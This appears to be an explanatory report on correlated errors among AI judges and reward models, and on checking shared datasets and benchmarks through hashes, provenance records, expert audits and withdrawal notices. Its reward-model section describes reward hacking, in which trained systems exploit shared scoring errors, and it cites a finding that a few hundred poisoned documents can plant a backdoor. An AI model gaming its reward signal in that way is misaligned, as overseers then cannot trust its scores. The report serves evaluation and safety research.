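Suppose a judge knows the correct answer to 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and none of the other 20. If it makes the same mistake as the judge on 12 of the 20, the judge gives it 72 marks instead of 60. A stronger model answers 95 questions correctly, including all of the judge's 80, and makes the same mistake as the judge on 3 of the remaining 5. The judge gives it 83 marks instead of 95. The judge ranks the two models correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 35 points to 11.

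AI judges can share errors even when they come from different developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people was treated as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if they had been independent. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Ten human labels, by contrast, were equivalent to four to six independent ones, depending on the dataset. However, people often disagree about these sentences, so a "wrong" judgement may be only a minority opinion.

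Other panels give similar figures. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. That panel still did better than any single judge in it.

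Lower correlation does not always bring much benefit. Gorbett and colleagues studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent. In the experiments with 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. Another method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity gave a slightly higher share for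 pairs from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. For example, sixty-one cannot be both smaller and larger than seventy-two, so if two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Logic provides the independent check, but it cannot detect the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

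Comparing AI judges with people can reveal a bias that most of the judges share. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five AI judges with human experts on 302 answers. Four were too lenient. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was slightly too strict but came closest to the experts. Without the experts, GPT-5.4 might have seemed to be the faulty judge because it differed from the other four.

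### Reward models that share a history

Errors in a reward model do more harm than errors in a judge that only reports scores, because an AI system trained to get high scores from a reward model learns to exploit its errors. Researchers call this reward hacking. A common defence is to average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they won't all overrate the same answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*, using models that are small by today's standards. They ran pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, five times from different random starting points. From each pretrained model they made five reward models, all trained on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the researchers used one of them to select the highest-scoring answer from many,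 the others from the same pretraining run rated that answer too highly, while those from other runs gave it lower scores.

Averaging five reward models helped, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. In one test, the researchers used reward models to choose the best of many summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. The chosen summary scored higher 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3 per cent with five from the same pretraining run, and 90 per cent with five from different runs.

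All the reward models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the models' averaged scores to train a chatbot, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data. A system trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long as before. The larger reward model's assessment of such changes was not fully independent, because it had been trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on those data, revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

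Later work has explained why more reward models cannot remove these errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all the judges, just as the positions of machines on a building site cannot reveal a wrong base coordinate. They also calculate how much damage the error can do when a system searches for the answer with the highest average score. If the average score has an error with variance v and the system chooses among K answers, then under their assumptions the winning answer's expected score exceeds its true quality by at most

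√(2v ln K)

apart from any constant bias. Suppose that each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the system chooses among 100 answers. With five independent judges, v is 0.2 and the limit is 1.4. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6 and the limit rises to 2.4. Adding any number of similar judges cannot bring it below 2.1.

Researchers still sometimes test a remedy with a judge trained on the same data as the model they are testing. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) merge several specialised parts into a single reward model and report that this generally resists reward hacking better than averaging does. But the larger reward model that supplied their reference scores had learned from the same preference data, so it may have missed errors that came from those data. They also had GPT-4.1 nano compare answers, which is a more independent check.

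### How much agreement should we expect?

Many researchers call excessive similarity between AI models monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that how much monoculture a researcher measures depends on how similar they would expect independent models to be. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

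Differences in question difficulty alone can make errors look correlated. Suppose two models each answer 95 per cent of easy questions and 45 per cent of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Each model is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both models are wrong on 15 per cent of the questions, because most of the errors fall on the hard ones. If their errors were independent across the whole test, that figure would be 9 per cent. The correlation is 0.30, and nine such models would count as only 2.6 independent ones.

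Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from both leaderboards, using item response theory to account for question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But this method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has the same misconception about a question, the method may simply classify it as hard.

The choice of models matters for the same reason. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, they found little excess correlation, although these models probably have much in common. Excess correlation appeared as they added models from other companies, because some of those could answer questions that all of OpenAI's models got wrong. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can fully account for any amount of agreement.

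The HELM data could not settle whether monoculture is real. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two groups that seemed to reflect who had developed them, not which subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some monoculture. They recommend that researchers justify their choice of models, questions and baseline, then check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

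*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* avoided part of the problem by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty. On its main dataset, difficulty explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. This is not conclusive, because a sentence that is easy for people may be hard for AI models.

A developer who relies on agreement between models faces the same risk whatever causes their errors to coincide. Knight and Leveson took this view of their programs, since the reason programs fail together makes no difference in operation. The cause does affect the remedy, because more capable models should help if the questions are simply hard, but if the models have learned the same false claim, the developer needs a source that has not learned it.

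### Which sources are furthest from the reference?

A check does not have to be very precise if it is independent of the reference, which is why a receiver can test accurate corrections against its own less accurate, uncorrected position. Another AI model is usually the least independent check. It was probably trained on much of the same web text, and perhaps on the same preference data or even the reference itself. It can still catch errors it has not learned, as when strong models exposed wrong answer keys.

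How independent another dataset is depends on where its answers came from. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did not use the preference benchmark RewardBench 2 because some of its answer keys come from AI models. The keys for questions of fact, for example, rest on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, so a developer who tested either model on those questions would partly be comparing it with itself. A dataset whose answers come from other people and other records is a much better check, but a dataset's name rarely shows where its answers came from.

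Human experts can judge an answer from their own knowledge, without seeing the key. They are not completely independent of AI models, because the models learn from what people write. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were too optimistic or pessimistic on largely the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five subject areas. Experts also become less independent if they consult AI models before they answer. In 179 forecasting questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced people, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

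A computer-checked proof does not depend on anyone's opinion of whether the result is true. A program such as Lean checks by fixed rules that every step follows from the definitions and axioms, so it will reject a wrong step even if the training data of the AI model that wrote the proof contained a false belief. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For instance, the Lean checks that Jo and colleagues provide for their proofs can confirm that the theorems follow from their definition of independence, but not that the definition is the right one for a given purpose. Such proofs are seldom possible outside mathematics and precisely specified software.

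Measured outcomes, such as whether an event forecast on Metaculus happened, are even more independent because they don't rely on what the models or forecasters believed. But outcomes can take years to arrive, and many questions, such as which of two letters is more tactful, never have one. A measured outcome is independent only if the measurement doesn't depend on the reference itself.

Even a source that is independent of a panel of judges makes errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that a developer who compares the panel with only one outside source cannot tell random errors in that source from errors the whole panel shares. With two outside sources whose errors are independent of each other, the developer can tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab consider this independence most credible when the two sources work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the panel,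 and less credible when both are closely related language models.

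## Which protections test whether shared AI data are correct?

Hashes, digital signatures and provenance records can show that a dataset is unchanged and where it came from, but not that it is correct. Testing correctness requires comparing the data with experts' own answers, independently known facts, a separately built test set or measured outcomes. Official guidance is much more specific about origin than about correctness. Even when a check finds an error, people who have already downloaded the data may never hear of it.

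### Is it the same file, and who released it?

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character produces a different code, and finding another file with the same code is practically impossible. The publisher posts the hash, and anyone who downloads the dataset computes it again and compares the two. This takes almost no effort. It is especially useful for image collections distributed as lists of web addresses, because the picture at an address can change after the curator lists it. The check also rejects a picture that a website has only compressed again.

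A hash cannot reveal an error that was already in the file when the publisher computed the hash. The roughly 2,000 wrong scores in UltraFeedback were in the original file, so a hash check would have passed them and confirmed only that every user had the same errors.

A digital signature also proves who released the file. The publisher computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The main burden is guarding the secret key. As with authenticated SBAS messages, a valid signature does not rule out an honest mistake by the signer.

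A provenance record lists where each item came from and what people have done to it since. It takes more work, because everyone who handles the data has to document every change, and an accurate record can still lead back to a false source. But it can help indirectly with correctness. When someone finds a wrong answer in MMLU-Pro, a good record would show that JudgeBench contains a copy of it. It would also show whether two datasets that agree share a source, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that they are correct.

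### What official guidance recommends

*AI Data Security*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand, lists ten general practices. Three concern where data come from and whether they have changed: tracking provenance, checking hashes and signing revisions. Six concern secure computing, access, encryption, storage, privacy and deletion, and the other is regular risk assessment. Only the practice on provenance includes advice to use accurate data, from authoritative sources where possible, and the agencies do not explain there how to check whether a particular record is right.

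Later in the document, the agencies recommend fact-checking, and they want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material. They also acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed provenance records attached to files such as pictures, cannot establish whether the content is true. They call filtering out bad training data "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical for now to prescribe precise methods.

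For data collected from the web, they suggest that a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This helps against someone who controls a few sites, but it is a consistency check, so it would accept a wrong caption that hundreds of sites had copied from one news agency.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor almost regardless of how much clean text surrounded them, so adding clean data probably offers little protection against backdoors.

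Their rule for telling an attack from natural change is also doubtful. They write that gradual changes in a system's performance more likely come from data drift, and abrupt ones from an attacker. But their first example of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be abrupt and accidental.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (2025) has a similar emphasis. Standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that makes a model worse at everything. NIST calls poisoning aimed at a few chosen outputs "notoriously challenging to defend against". It recommends access controls, data cleaning and validation, and proof of provenance and integrity. For text collected from the web, it recommends published hashes as a basic check and warns that finding poisoned data in a large collection may be very difficult. The taxonomy mostly does not cover accidental errors.

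Many of the cleaning methods that NIST describes look for examples unlike the rest, so they can remove correct but unusual records and keep wrong but ordinary ones. One method comes closer to testing correctness by leaving out examples that make the model less accurate when added to the training data. But it can require much more training, and the developer needs a correct answer key to measure accuracy. If the key contains the same mistake as the training data, the method will tend to keep the wrong examples.

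### Checking the content

In expert re-annotation, specialists answer the questions again, ideally without seeing the answer key, and then investigate every disagreement. This takes a lot of their time, but it can reveal problems that don't show in an average. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of MMLU that put the share of questions with errors at 6.49 per cent overall, but at 57 per cent among the virology questions it analysed.

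Experts miss errors too, especially when a problem takes hours to solve. In an early second review of 35 FrontierMath problems, mathematicians found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions, according to systems-analysis.ru. The 2026 audit found errors in 42 per cent of all problems, or about 15 in every 35. The two reviews may have defined errors differently, but the earlier one probably missed several.

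Epoch AI reports that every model's score rose after the corrections to FrontierMath, while the ranking stayed similar. The errors therefore made little difference to anyone choosing between models, but they led anyone using the benchmark to judge how good AI was at mathematics to underestimate every model.

A cheaper approach is to check a random sample of questions against answers that someone already knows from another source, as a surveyor checks a base station against old marks. If a share p of the dataset's answers is wrong, a sample of n questions contains at least one wrong answer with probability

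1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking 100 questions has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error if 3 per cent of the answers are wrong, but only a 10 per cent chance if 0.1 per cent are wrong. The check is therefore likely to catch widespread carelessness but likely to miss a handful of errors, whether accidental or planted. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because questions whose answers are already known tend to be easier.

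A mathematics test can sometimes work without an answer key. Epoch AI has built a set of 68 problems for which the program Lean checks each proof. The formal statements of 50 problems came from a Google project, and Epoch AI had AI systems write the other 18. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of these statements may not express the intended problem, an error that Lean would not detect.

A separately built test set shows whether a model does as well on other questions. If a model scores 90 per cent on a popular set and 75 per cent on an equally difficult new one, contamination is a likely reason. Because it is hard to show that two sets are equally difficult, *Excess Separability*, a 2026 paper on detecting contamination, proposes that authors release a matched twin with every new benchmark, dividing the questions between the two at random. Four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, have no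 such twin, so an auditor has to commission new questions and justify the claim that they match the originals. Even a twin is a weak test of the answer key, because the same people wrote both halves and probably made the same kinds of mistakes in each. Other people should write the second set if it is meant to test the answer key.

They also need to use other material. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-scan collections, describes how collections with different names can contain the same scans. Removing duplicates isn't enough, because neighbouring slices through one patient's tumour are different images with nearly the same content. If most healthy scans came from one hospital and most tumour scans from another, a model could also score well by recognising the hospital.

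*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends that an organisation write a test set for its own application, but a small set gives a rough result. If a model answers 80 per cent of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model with a true rate of 83 per cent. A test of this size can still reveal a large error in the shared reference.

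Measured outcomes are the most independent check, though often a slow one. They do not test forecasting if the model learned them in training, because the model can then score well by remembering them, even though the outcomes themselves are correct.

### Keeping the test set secret

A private test set is meant to prevent contamination, and it also makes the questions harder for outsiders to tamper with. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five ways a model can get information about the answers, and argue that secrecy stops only one.

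| What reaches the model | Does secrecy stop it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions or answers, in training | Yes | Removing them from the training data |
| The documents from which the authors wrote the questions | No | Questions that combine several sources |
| The outcome that a question asks it to predict | No | Events still undecided when training ends |
| Many similar questions | No | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
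| The answer, found during the test itself | No | Isolating the system and reading its transcript |

The last possibility depends on how someone runs the test, so the publisher of a benchmark can't rule it out in advance. Angulo and colleagues therefore want every score to come with a statement about contamination, in which "unknown" is an acceptable entry. None of the 41 documents they examined covered all five possibilities. But the two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the survey's more detailed figures are uncertain.

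Secrecy also makes the answer key harder to check. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, could not audit the hidden test sets of some benchmarks and examined the published validation questions instead. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot reproduce results on hidden questions. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its provider's servers.

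Users therefore have to trust the curator, who may have other interests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examined companies that both sell training data to AI developers and rank the developers' models. The researchers simulated two such companies. GPT-4o played one company's experts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the other's. Each model answered the same 10,000 requests, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. Both simulated companies then compared the two trained copies on 805 other requests.

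GPT-4o chose the model trained on its own answers 50.7 per cent of the time, and Claude chose the one trained on Claude's answers 60.9 per cent of the time. On the Elo scale, which many chatbot rankings use, the Claude-trained model was 81 points ahead when Claude judged and 7 points behind when GPT-4o judged. Neither simulated company had cheated or leaked a question. The experiment does not show how large the bias would be with human experts, or which judge was closer to the truth.

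Independent evaluators could reduce this problem, but there are few. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Developers carried out 68 per cent of these evaluations internally and funded some of the outside evaluators.

Several proposals combine secrecy with later inspection. According to *AI Competitions*, the benchmark FACTS Grounding publishes half of its questions, so a model that does much better on the public half has probably seen those questions before. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam whose questions become public afterwards. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that curators publish hashes of the questions and answers before a test, then later reveal a random part of the questions and answers themselves. The hashes would prove that nobody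 had changed the revealed answers, and outside experts could check whether those answers were right.

Releasing even a small random sample of questions can help reveal errors. With errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems, a random dozen would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one faulty problem, and would have included about five on average. Reviewers would still have had to recognise the errors. In all these schemes, people may also act on wrong scores before the questions become public.

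### Warning people who already have the data

During a landing approach, an aircraft's navigation system has to warn the pilot within six seconds if the position error may be dangerously large. It can do this because its receiver continuously picks up the signal that carries the data, and that signal can also mark the data as unusable. An AI developer, by contrast, may download a dataset once and never contact the publisher again. The publisher often doesn't know who the users are, so a correction reaches mainly those who look for it.

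Datasets can stay in use long after they are withdrawn. In April 2019, the creators of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos for tracking people, took them down after critics objected to how they had collected the images. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined a 20 per cent sample of later papers. The sampled papers from 2020 included 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, counting datasets and models derived from them. This suggests more than 600 uses in published research that year.

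The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two archives, and parts of both datasets survived in derived collections. A user who checked the official websites would have found only filler text on one and an error message on the other. The creators had withdrawn the data for reasons other than wrong labels, but wrong labels would have spread through the same copies. MS-Celeb-1M was known to contain many errors, and other researchers had produced five cleaned-up versions, but someone who used the original would not necessarily have known about them.

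Newer datasets often have version numbers. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test of whether software can recognise malicious add-ons for AI agents, plans a new release whenever a label is corrected. Old releases will stay available so that others can reproduce earlier results, and the paper asks researchers to state which release they used. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) lists corrections in a file next to the data. In *SURGE* (2026), a collection of social media posts, deletions take effect only with the next version. Version numbers help readers interpret a score, but they don't alert someone who is still using an old copy.

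San Joaquin and colleagues find little guidance on when and how to withdraw a benchmark. They propose that whoever withdraws one should publish the reasons, explain how to interpret earlier results, and notify important users directly. Public bodies such as the EU's AI Office could keep lists of withdrawn benchmarks. Replacing a benchmark is easier than replacing training data, because developers can run the corrected test on existing models. But a company with a leading score on a benchmark has little incentive to give it up, and its creators have a reputation to protect.

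Even a conscientious publisher may need weeks to correct an error. With FrontierMath, 32 days passed between Epoch AI's first warning, on 11 May 2026, and the corrected version. Websites that republish the data can add to the delay. In April, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still showed data from January and listed its next update as expected in May, which would have been too early to include the corrected scores.

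Corrections to official guidance can be just as easy to miss. NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks, in March 2025 and has since posted two notices on the report's web page. In April it announced a corrected file, and in June it reported another error but left it for a possible future revision. Someone who had saved the original file would have seen neither notice without returning to the page.

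Hashes could make such warnings faster. *AI Data Security* already advises developers to verify the certificate of their training database before every run and to stop if it fails. The software that makes this check could also look up each file's hash in a signed list of withdrawn versions. But a derived dataset has a different hash, so the software would recognise it only if a provenance record linked it to the original.
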